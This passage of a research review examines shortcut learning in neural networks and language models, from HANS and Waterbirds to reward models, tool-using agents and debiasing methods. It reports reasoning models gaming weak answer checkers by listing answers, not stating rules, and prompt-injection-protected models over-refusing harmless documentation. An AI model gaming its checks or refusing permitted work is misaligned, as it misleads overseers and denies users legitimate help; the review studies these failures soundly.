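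Evidence from trained language models can't settle the question either. Biderman and colleagues note that the progression from single words to pairs and then triples holds across model sizes and architectures, so a peculiarity of one architecture can't explain it. But all those models learned from gradients, and the cause could be gradient training or something the architectures share.

### Searching for weights without gradients

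The simplest way to train a network without gradients is to guess and check, drawing random weights until a set fits the training data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experimental studies with opposite conclusions. Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent, and that it improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that experiment, and in their own tests guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks.

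Alexander and colleagues then studied a simpler problem that they could analyse mathematically. A model made of a product of weight matrices has to recover a low-rank matrix, one whose entries are all determined by a few patterns, from a limited number of measurements. Guess and check gets worse as the model gets wider, until it is no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well on this problem. Making the model deeper improves guess and check until it recovers the matrix perfectly.

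This is the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent, but it doesn't cover standard networks. The result on width applies only to networks with an activation function such as tanh or sine, or with no activation function, so it excludes ReLU networks. The result on depth applies only to linear models.

The test in this study is closer to a test for shortcuts than an ordinary test set is. The training data give no information about the measurements it uses, so success depends entirely on which solution the method selects from those that fit the training data. But the data contain no shortcut, so the results don't show whether guess and check would choose one.

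The two-cue model gives an answer for one very simple case. Suppose that both cues are always right in training and there is no noise. Weights $w_s$ on the shortcut and $w_c$ on the intended feature then fit the data if $Bw_s + w_c > 0$. They also give the right answer when the shortcut is reversed if $w_c > Bw_s$. If random draws are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of fitting weights that pass this second test is

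$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{B}.$$

The share of random solutions that pass is 70% for $B = 0.5$, 50% for $B = 1$ and 6% for $B = 10$, so a strong cue produces a shortcut in most of them, even without gradients. Gradient descent from zero weights always moves in the direction $(B, 1)$, so its solution passes whenever $B$ is below 1 and fails whenever $B$ is above 1.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

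To separate the causes, researchers could plant a shortcut in a small dataset and vary the training method while keeping the architecture fixed. They would find some networks by guess and check, drawing random weights until a network fits the training data, and train others with SGD, Adam and Muon from starting weights drawn from the same distribution. They would tune the optimisers with equal care and train those networks to the same training loss. They would then test all the networks on data that reverses the shortcut and was not used for tuning.

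If the randomly found networks relied on the shortcut as much as the trained ones, the architecture and the data would be enough to explain that reliance, whereas any extra reliance in the trained networks would come from training. Comparing the optimisers, and repeating the runs with squared error instead of cross-entropy, would show how much depends on the update rule and the loss. Repeating the experiment with a second architecture would show whether the answer holds there too. The experiment would also have to vary the strength of the shortcut, since the Muon study found that changing it can reverse the ranking of the optimisers.

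The main obstacle is the amount of computation that guess and check needs. If a random network has an even chance of getting each example right, fitting 30 examples takes about a billion draws. If a shortcut is 95% reliable, only one or two of those 30 examples will be exceptions. The experiment could therefore compare how the methods choose between two cues that both fit the data, but could show little about how networks memorise exceptions in datasets as large as Waterbirds.

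## Do large language models still learn shortcuts?

Most of the theory about shortcuts concerns networks that start from random weights and have to learn the shortcut and the intended feature together. A large language model has already learned a lot about language before it is given a particular task. If it already represents the intended feature, the shortcut has a smaller advantage, and a few counterexamples may be enough to make the model use the intended feature instead.

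### Pretraining and counterexamples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu, Lalwani and colleagues trained several models on MultiNLI for up to 20 epochs and tested them on HANS, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random starting weights | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT, smaller version | 84.5% | 62.5% |
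| BERT, larger version | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Pretraining might have taught these models a rule that MultiNLI doesn't contain. Tu and colleagues found instead that the models learn the rule from rare exceptions in MultiNLI itself. In 727 of its training examples, about one in 540, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. (McCoy and colleagues counted only 261, presumably by a stricter criterion.)

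To test how much such exceptions mattered, the team removed non-entailed training examples, starting with those with the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not hurt performance. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, the models had probably also been learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

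Pretraining helped much less on PAWS, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its pairs use nearly the same words in a different order. For example, one question asks whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, and the other asks whether all are dumb or some are smart. Pretrained models that were then trained on a large set of paired questions scored between 36% and 43% on PAWS, compared with 41% for BERT without pretraining. That training set has only 247 counterexamples like those in PAWS, and PAWS sentences are harder. After direct training on about 12,000 examples, the models reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. The number of counterexamples a pretrained model needs therefore depends on how difficult the intended feature is.

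The exceptions also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MultiNLI as a whole stopped improving after about five epochs, but accuracy on new high-overlap exceptions kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when ordinary test accuracy levels off will therefore stop while the model is still improving on the exceptions.

### Answering from memory

Many people now prompt a language model with a description of the task instead of fine-tuning it on a labelled dataset. A model used this way can't learn artefacts from fine-tuning data, but it may still have learned shortcuts during pretraining.

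McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied attestation bias, a model's tendency to accept a hypothesis because its training text supports it, whatever the premise says. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They could not search the training text, so they asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and used the answer as a sign of what the model remembered.

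They then replaced each premise with an unrelated statement about the same people or things. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't entail that he is a politician from Texas. The three models were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to accept the hypothesis wrongly when they already believed it. (About a tenth of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by accident, so a few of these answers were right.)

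Changing the names had a large effect too. If India exports tons of rice, it exports rice, and the same holds for any other country and food. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of such entailments with the original names, but only 55.3% when McKenna and colleagues substituted other common names.

The bias makes a model look better than it is when memory and the correct label agree. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on examples where the two agree and 10.8 where they conflict. PaLM's score fell from 79.1 to 31.5.

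McKenna and colleagues found a subtler cue in word frequencies. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". With the names hidden, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis.

LLaMA and PaLM had no training after pretraining, so pretraining must be the source of both biases. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts attestation bias with the hypothesis-only effect, which comes from artefacts in a labelled dataset. Remembering facts helps a model predict text, and becomes a shortcut only when the task is to judge what follows from a premise.

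### Old heuristics in prompted models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested prompted models on the three HANS heuristics and on altered MultiNLI examples. In one alteration, they added a true statement containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the end of the hypothesis. This adds a cue for contradiction without changing the correct label. The table gives the models' accuracy when they answered directly and when prompted to reason step by step.

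| Model | Ordinary MultiNLI, direct | Negation added, direct | Negation added, step by step | Constituent heuristic wrong, direct | Constituent heuristic wrong, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 54.3% | 58.3% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 53.1% | 65.2% | 47.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 39.8% | 51.5% | 40.2% | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 52.4% | 56.6% | 34.9% | 25.3% |

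Negation accounts for only part of GPT-4's 31-point drop. In another test, Yuan and colleagues inserted repeated phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", and GPT-4 still lost 18 points, so some of the drop seems to come from adding odd material to a sentence.

Step-by-step reasoning helped every model in the table with negation, but made two of them worse on the constituent heuristic. Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. The three Llama 2 models fit this pattern when the prompt included worked examples: their scores on the constituent test fell from 33.1% to 12.1% to 1.6% as size increased from 7 to 70 billion weights. Without those examples, the largest of the three did best, and GPT-4 did better than all three.

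These are old models, and GPT-4 had already largely overcome two of the three HANS heuristics. A later study, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), found that models still tended to do better on inference with metaphors when the two sentences shared more words. This correlation doesn't show that the models relied on overlap, because pairs with less overlap may also be harder in other ways.

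### Cues in the prompt

A prompt with worked examples can itself contain a shortcut. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave GPT-2 and OPT models four labelled reviews and another to classify. They added a neutral word or sentence, such as "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label and to test reviews with the other label.

GPT-2 large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22% when the added word was "movie". The accuracy of the largest OPT model tested, with 13 billion weights, fell from 96% to 62% on SST-2 with the added sentence. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points when the cue appeared in the prompt's examples but not in the test input, so the cue had not simply made the examples confusing. One example containing the cue, in a prompt with eight examples, was enough to cause a large drop.

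Larger models often, but not always, lost more accuracy. On product reviews, the largest OPT model lost 35 points with the added sentence, while a model about a fifth of its size lost 59. The smallest GPT-2 model's accuracy barely changed in some tests because it was already close to chance.

Unlike gradient descent, learning from a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a shortcut learned this way lasts only as long as the prompt. Gradient starvation and margin maximisation can't occur while the model processes the prompt, because nothing is minimising a loss on its examples. A simpler explanation is that the cue fits a few examples as well as the meaning of the reviews does, and the model learned during pretraining to continue patterns in its context.

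### Answering by sentence pattern

Developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, in which a model learns from many requests paired with good responses. Instruction-tuning datasets often use a few fixed phrasings for each kind of task, so the form of a request can reveal its subject.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* using syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. The nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" follows the same pattern, and a model still answered "France". The team suspected that models learn to associate such patterns with subject areas and sometimes answer based on the pattern instead of the meaning.

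To test this under controlled conditions, they built a dataset from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object, such as a place to its country or a film to its genre. The facts covered 17 kinds of relation in four areas: places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of relation had its own template. One version of the template for countries was "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [object]". The wording was deliberately vague so that it would not reveal which area a fact came from.

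Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open language models that had already learned from trillions of words and word fragments, on 21,606 of these examples. They then tested each model on five versions of the prompts:

- the exact wording used in training
- the same template with synonyms
- the same template with antonyms, which changes the meaning
- the same template filled with random words of the right parts of speech
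- a paraphrase with the same meaning but a different template

For each version, they also paired facts from one area with a template from another, such as a country fact with the template for genres. If the model had learned the facts independently of the templates, this switch should have made little difference. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' accuracy with the usual template, then with one from another area.

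| Version of the prompt | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

With the usual template, antonyms barely lowered accuracy, so the models' answers depended little on what those words meant. Switching to another area's template cut accuracy by 37 to 54 points in the first three rows. Larger models handled paraphrases of the usual template much better, but they were no more reliable when the template came from another area.

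The random-word prompts keep the sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on the sequence alone should have done well on them. Accuracy was 13% to 24%, which suggests that the models also needed familiar words or a fluent sentence.

The vague wording is also a problem, because when a prompt says only that a subject is associated with something, the template may be the best evidence of what kind of answer is expected. A good predictor would use it, much as it would use the hospital to help interpret an unclear chest X-ray. The experiment shows clearly that fine-tuning can tie facts to sentence patterns, but it doesn't show that the models failed to use a clearer cue.

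Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in models they had not fine-tuned, using tasks from FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection. One task was to classify the sentiment of tweets. For each tweet, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly when given the template's exact wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms.

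| Model | Familiar templates | Unfamiliar templates |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

This evidence is much weaker than that from the controlled experiment. The "unfamiliar" templates are defined as those on which the model had already failed, so it would probably fail again after a small change of wording, whatever caused the first failure. Only OLMo 2 is known to have been trained on these tasks, and Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also report that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a request.

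### Length and style in reward models

After instruction tuning, developers often train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If it gives the preferred answer a score $r_A$ and the other $r_B$, its usual training loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}\right).$$

The reward model is trained with the logistic loss, where the margin is the difference in scores between the preferred and rejected responses. A strong length cue can make this margin large, which leaves little gradient for learning about quality.

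Length is the best-known shortcut in these models, but there are many others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures five cues: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds agreement with the user, a confident tone and the position of the answer, and reports that current reward models still have such biases. Ravuru and Srivastava also found cues of length, formatting and apologetic refusal in preference data, but did not test whether a model used them.

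The length effect varies in size and direction. Four sets of results in *One Bias After Another* (2026) show correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.47, even though the reward models had been trained to avoid length bias. A correlation alone doesn't prove that length is a shortcut, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. On mathematics problems, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave longer answers lower scores. Reward models therefore probably learn whichever association with length their training data contain.

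Tests that control for style give better evidence. *SteerRM* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, RM-Bench, in which style does not help to identify the better answer in the hardest comparisons. Many reward models did little better than guessing on those comparisons. A shortcut in a reward model can spread to the language model trained on its scores, because the language model gets higher scores for producing the cue.

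### Agents that respond to the wrong cue

Some language models act as agents, which can use tools such as web search or a program that runs code. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an unnecessary search does not lower the reward.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, and used different cues in separate runs. They then added the same cue to new mathematics problems and counted how often the model searched the web.

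| Cue | Extra searches on harder mathematics | Extra searches on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | +19.9 points | +39.2 points |
| "Reference" tag | +7.7 points | +20.1 points |
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |

An agent trained without the cue searched at most 1.8 points more often when the cue was present. Accuracy tests could easily miss the problem. On school mathematics, the web index tag increased searches by 39 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

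Adding code-related cues to the mathematics problems did not produce a comparable shortcut towards using Python. During training, the agent got better at answering factual questions but barely improved at mathematics, so Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since adding code-related cues to the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points.

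When 80% of the training examples with the answer-tag cue were factual questions, the cue raised the search rate on harder mathematics by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. The exact threshold is uncertain because each setting had only one training run of 30 steps. Penalising searches that a second model judged unnecessary brought the effect close to zero, which supports the idea that the shortcut persists because ordinary rewards do not discourage it.

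Training meant to protect agents can create shortcuts too. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user did not request. Developers use examples of harmless and malicious text to train models to ignore such instructions. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that some models learn surface signs of an attack instead of what makes it harmful.

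Researchers tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 61 harmless passages of technical documentation containing words such as "bypass" and "override". The original models refused none of the passages, while four protected versions refused between 25% and 71%. Some protected models also became worse at recognising attacks. This is good evidence of over-refusal and suggests that particular words trigger it, but a stricter test would change only those words in each passage.

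Four of the protected models also failed to produce a valid first action in 46% to 77% of 97 harmless agent tasks, compared with 2% to 3% for the original models. Li and Zhao attribute this to shortcuts as well, but the failures occurred before the agents had read any outside material, and many were badly formatted output. The training may instead have damaged the models' ability to call tools. It doesn't always do so, since Meta's own protected model produced a valid first action in 95% of tasks and rarely refused harmless text.

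### What tests of newer models show

Reasoning models can also exploit weaknesses in the program that checks their answers. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts reasoning as a shortcut if the answer passes only while a hint or a loophole in the checker is present. This definition is broader than shortcut learning from a dataset, because the weakness may be in the grading rather than the examples.

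In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A checker that tests only whether the given trains are classified correctly accepts such a list. To detect it, the researchers renamed the trains and their cars and checked the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming and a list of names doesn't.

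Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which had been trained with automatically checked rewards, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5 mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. In a controlled experiment, the team trained two copies of a model with different checkers. The copy with the weak checker increasingly exploited it, while the copy whose checker renamed the objects did not. The training reward therefore caused the behaviour in that model and very likely contributed to it in the others.

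*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.6 Sol on CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Many of its questions can be answered with a simple shortcut, which is to compare the first two probabilities given and check whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, scored 87% using features such as these. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84% when it answered directly and 94% with extended reasoning.

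Clarke and colleagues then removed information needed to work out the answers. Removing the background and the description of what causes what lowered five models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. With some or all of the probabilities missing, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy over 100 attempts from 100% to about zero.

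The researchers think the models probably learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of the dataset in their training text, but can't confirm this because the training data are secret. A model might also guess a missing cause or probability from general knowledge, or answer some questions correctly from their structure alone. The single-word deletion shows that GPT-5.2 can be very sensitive to an irrelevant detail, but it doesn't show that "hard" predicted the answer in its training data.

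They also report that the models did no better than guessing on CounterBench, a similar benchmark, while the random forest scored 79%. But the models had to answer in one word, and all of them, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48% and 53%. Scores this similar may reflect the prompt or the benchmark more than the models' reasoning.

None of these tests isolates a dataset shortcut in the strongest models of late 2026. To do that, researchers would need to change a suspected cue while keeping the question answerable, then compare the effect with that of an equally small change elsewhere in the question.

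## Which changes to data or training reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Removing a cue from a test input shows what a trained model relies on. Whether a change to the data or training reduces that reliance is also evidence about why models learn shortcuts. For example, if correlations in the data were the only cause, balancing the data would be enough to prevent shortcut learning.

### Balancing the labels

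Gururangan and colleagues had suggested spreading each cue evenly across the labels instead of deleting examples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization*, did this by giving each training example the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{P(y \mid h)},$$

where $P(y \mid h)$ is the probability of the label $y$ given the hypothesis $h$ alone. Suppose that 80% of the hypotheses containing "no" are contradictions, 10% are neutral and 10% are entailments. Each contradiction then gets a weight of 1.25 and each of the others a weight of 10, so the three labels have the same total weight and "no" predicts nothing.

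Zhang and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a BERT model that received only hypotheses. A small error in a probability near zero can make a weight very large, so they smoothed the weights. They then retrained DIIN, the strongest network in the earlier test of easy and hard examples. As before, an example is easy if a hypothesis-only classifier gets it right.

| Training | All examples | Easy | Hard |
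|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ordinary | 87.0% | 93.5% | 73.8% |
| SNLI, balanced | 78.9% | 80.7% | 75.4% |
| MultiNLI, ordinary | 76.2% | 84.9% | 66.2% |
| MultiNLI, balanced | 66.7% | 70.6% | 62.2% |

Balancing cut the accuracy gap between easy and hard examples from 20 points to 5 on SNLI and from 19 to 8 on MultiNLI. But most of the change came from lower accuracy on easy examples, so the network relied less on the shortcut without getting much better at inference. On MultiNLI, accuracy on hard examples fell too, perhaps because training depended heavily on a few unusual examples.

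The benefit was clearer on JOCI, a dataset in which MultiNLI's artefacts tend to indicate the wrong label. Balancing raised the JOCI accuracy of the network trained on MultiNLI from 41.2% to 48.6%.

Reweighting examples cannot balance a cue that never occurs with some of the labels, such as "nobody is" in SNLI. Balancing such a cue requires new examples, like the film reviews that workers edited to reverse their sentiment.

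### Filtering, and what full balance would remove

Adversarial filtering deletes the examples that a trained model solves easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe an arms race between such filters and larger models. The first models scored 59% on SWAG and 47% on HellaSWAG, two filtered datasets about everyday situations. Later models reached 86% and 93%. On datasets of this kind, such gains typically took only a year or two.

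Schwartz and Stanovsky think the larger models found subtler correlations that the filters had missed. The scores alone can't establish this, because those models may also have become better at the task.

Their theoretical argument against balancing is stronger. Suppose there are four training reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". To balance the pairs as well, you would have to add each one with the opposite label, such as a negative "very good", which would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the information about the label.

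Fully balancing a dataset would also remove real knowledge. Elephants are usually taller than zebras, and a reader with no other information should assume so. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a model needs such default assumptions because most texts leave much of their context unstated. They accept that partial balancing can reduce some shortcuts and improve performance on new kinds of data. Their objection to full balancing is weaker for language inference, where a model that answers from remembered facts is ignoring the premise.

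Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. Suppose a metal token and the border of a chest X-ray both identify the hospital, and a linear model divides its weight between them. If you erase the token, the model can put all the weight on the border and rely on the hospital as much as before. Similarly, when McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, BERT seemed to replace the overlap heuristic with a rule about passive premises.

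### Training against a biased model

Another approach leaves the data alone and gives the shortcut to a separate model. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first trained a simple classifier on MultiNLI using only measures of how much the two sentences' words overlap. They then froze this biased model and trained a main model alongside it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label:

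$$\hat p \;\propto\; p_{\text{main}} \times p_{\text{biased}}.$$

This combination is called a product of experts. The training loss depends on $\hat p$, but at test time the main model works alone.

Suppose the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 95% and the main model still gives all labels equal probability. The combined probability is then also 95%, so the gradient for raising the main model's score for that label is only 0.05. This uses gradient starvation against the shortcut. Now suppose the biased model gives a neutral pair with high overlap 90% for entailment and 5% for each of the other labels. The main model must then give "neutral" about 95% for the combined probability of that label to reach 50%.

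The table gives BERT's accuracy on HANS and on ordinary MultiNLI examples. In the reweighting method, Clark and colleagues used the biased model only to give less weight to the examples it got right.

| Training method | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Product with learned trust | 64.0% | 84.3% |
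| Product with learned trust and a penalty | 66.2% | 84.0% |

HANS scores varied a lot between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. But a recurrent network without BERT's pretraining gained much less from the product, with its score rising only from 50.6% to 53.7%. Making the shortcut less rewarding helps more when the model can already extract the intended feature, which fits the earlier evidence that BERT encodes grammar it doesn't use.

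The formula is justified only if the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested a case where they are not, by adding two markers to MultiNLI hypotheses. The first usually indicated the label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable or random. The biased model received only the first marker.

When that marker was random, the main model learned to counteract the biased model's guess, so the remedy created a new shortcut in the opposite direction. Without the biased model, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the marker indicated, compared with about 33% if it had ignored the marker.

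They corrected this by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the biased model on each example, which raised the probability to 34.5%. But on other datasets the main model often learned to give the biased model no weight, so they added a penalty to prevent this. They chose the penalty's strength using the test sets, which makes those results less reliable.

All these versions require someone to know the shortcut in advance, though methods such as UNMASK can now propose candidates automatically.

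### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Group DRO trains on every group but gives more weight to those with high recent losses. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this is not enough for a large network, which can still memorise the minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with strong weight decay and early stopping. The need for these additions supports the view that memorising exceptions helps a network keep relying on a shortcut.

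Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice (JTT), a 2021 method, avoids this by first training an ordinary model and treating the training examples it misclassifies as a substitute for the minority groups. It then trains a second model with those examples weighted more heavily. If networks learn shortcuts first, most of the first model's errors should be exceptions to the shortcut. The method fails if the first model memorises the whole training set, because there are then no misclassified examples to use.

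JTT's success is therefore consistent with shortcuts being learned first, but any model that relied on the shortcut would make similar errors, regardless of what it had learned first. Deng and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group (56 images per group for Waterbirds), then gradually adding the rest of the unbalanced data. If models rely on shortcuts because they learn them first, balanced data should be needed mainly at the start of training.

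Their method improved worst-group accuracy by 2.8% on average over the best earlier method and trained up to ten times faster. However, they kept whichever version of the network did best on the worst group in the validation data. That version could have been saved before they had added much of the unbalanced data, so the result doesn't show that an early lead for the intended feature lasts.

Fazla and Hashemi also started from the idea that networks learn shortcuts first, but used it to choose training data. They trained one network to rely on the shortcut and a second to learn what the first had missed. They used the two networks' losses to estimate how hard the background and the bird were to learn in each image, then selected a tenth of the Waterbirds dataset based on these scores. An ordinary network trained on that tenth had 11.33% higher worst-group accuracy than one trained on the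 full dataset. The choice of examples can therefore matter more than their number, even with no change to the loss or the optimiser.

### Retraining only the last layer

These methods change what the whole network learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed much less. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of features,

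$$f(x) = w \cdot h(x),$$

where the earlier layers produce the features $h(x)$. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze $h$, discarded $w$ and fitted new weights on a small set with equal numbers from each group. They call this deep feature reweighting. It can't add a feature that the earlier layers don't extract, so it tests whether the intended feature was already there.

On Waterbirds, the new last layer was trained on about 500 images but had 2,048 input features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and averaged the results of ten fits to different balanced subsets.

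| Method | Where it uses group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training and validation data | 89.1% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Every method in the table started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but last-layer retraining had the advantage of fitting its new weights to validation images, which the other methods used only to choose settings. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the layer on training images instead, the method scored 90.2%, slightly below Group DRO.

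Differences of a point or two in such tables mean little. *SAGE* (2026) lists 89.9% for Group DRO on the same dataset, and scores for ordinary training vary even more between studies. Researchers also don't always rerun older methods, and *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes their scores from the original papers where it can. The output penalty and the margin-control losses reached at most 80.5% in tests by Puli and colleagues, but from a different baseline.

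Last-layer retraining also helped on other datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, where Group DRO reached 77.7%. In one test with stronger weight decay, retraining the last layer raised a Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%, so a network can score very poorly even when it has learned useful features.

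### Was the intended feature already there?

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the original Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. One network scored 73.8% in the worst group on ordinary images and 93.7% on these. Another, trained only on images in which bird and background matched, scored 38.4% on ordinary images and 94.0% on the grey ones. A network trained on birds without backgrounds scored 95.5%, so even the network that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background could recognise the birds almost as well, and its errors on ordinary images came from giving the background too much weight.

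But these networks may have learned their bird features from ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds, it scored 88.7%, compared with 92.9% for the networks that had. When they trained a network on Waterbirds from random starting weights, it scored 6.9% in the worst group, and retraining the last layer raised this to only 53.9%.

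They attribute this to the size of Waterbirds, which may be too small for a network to learn good features from scratch. Gradient starvation could also have contributed, and training from scratch on the birds alone would help separate the two causes. Either way, most of the success on Waterbirds shows that fine-tuning on a shortcut doesn't destroy a feature the network already has. It is weaker evidence about whether a network would learn that feature while the shortcut is present.

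CelebA gives better evidence on that point because it has over 30 times as many training images. A network trained on it from scratch rose from 39.8% to 85.0% after last-layer retraining, close to the 88.3% of a pretrained network. It must already have learned much of what it needed to recognise hair colour, despite the correlation with gender. The balanced data also corrected the shortage of blond examples, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

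These results seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored photographs of vehicles when a handwritten digit also predicted the label. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated that experiment with a smaller ResNet, starting from random weights. They also made easier versions by replacing the vehicle with an item of clothing or a different pair of digits. They then fitted a new last layer on balanced data to test whether the network had represented the harder picture.

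When the easy digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a network with a new last layer could classify the harder picture nearly as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched, the original network's answers followed it completely, and its accuracy in the worst group was 0%. A new last layer still worked well in the two easier versions of the task, but not in the version where the harder picture was a vehicle.

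As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the easy digits alone, so they could not have learned anything about the harder pictures, and then fitted new last layers. These networks scored 92.5% on the harder digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. Networks trained on both pictures with a perfect shortcut did about as well on clothing and vehicles, so their success with clothing may come from general-purpose features for simple shapes. There was clear evidence of extra learning only for the harder digits, where they scored 99% against the control's 92.5%.

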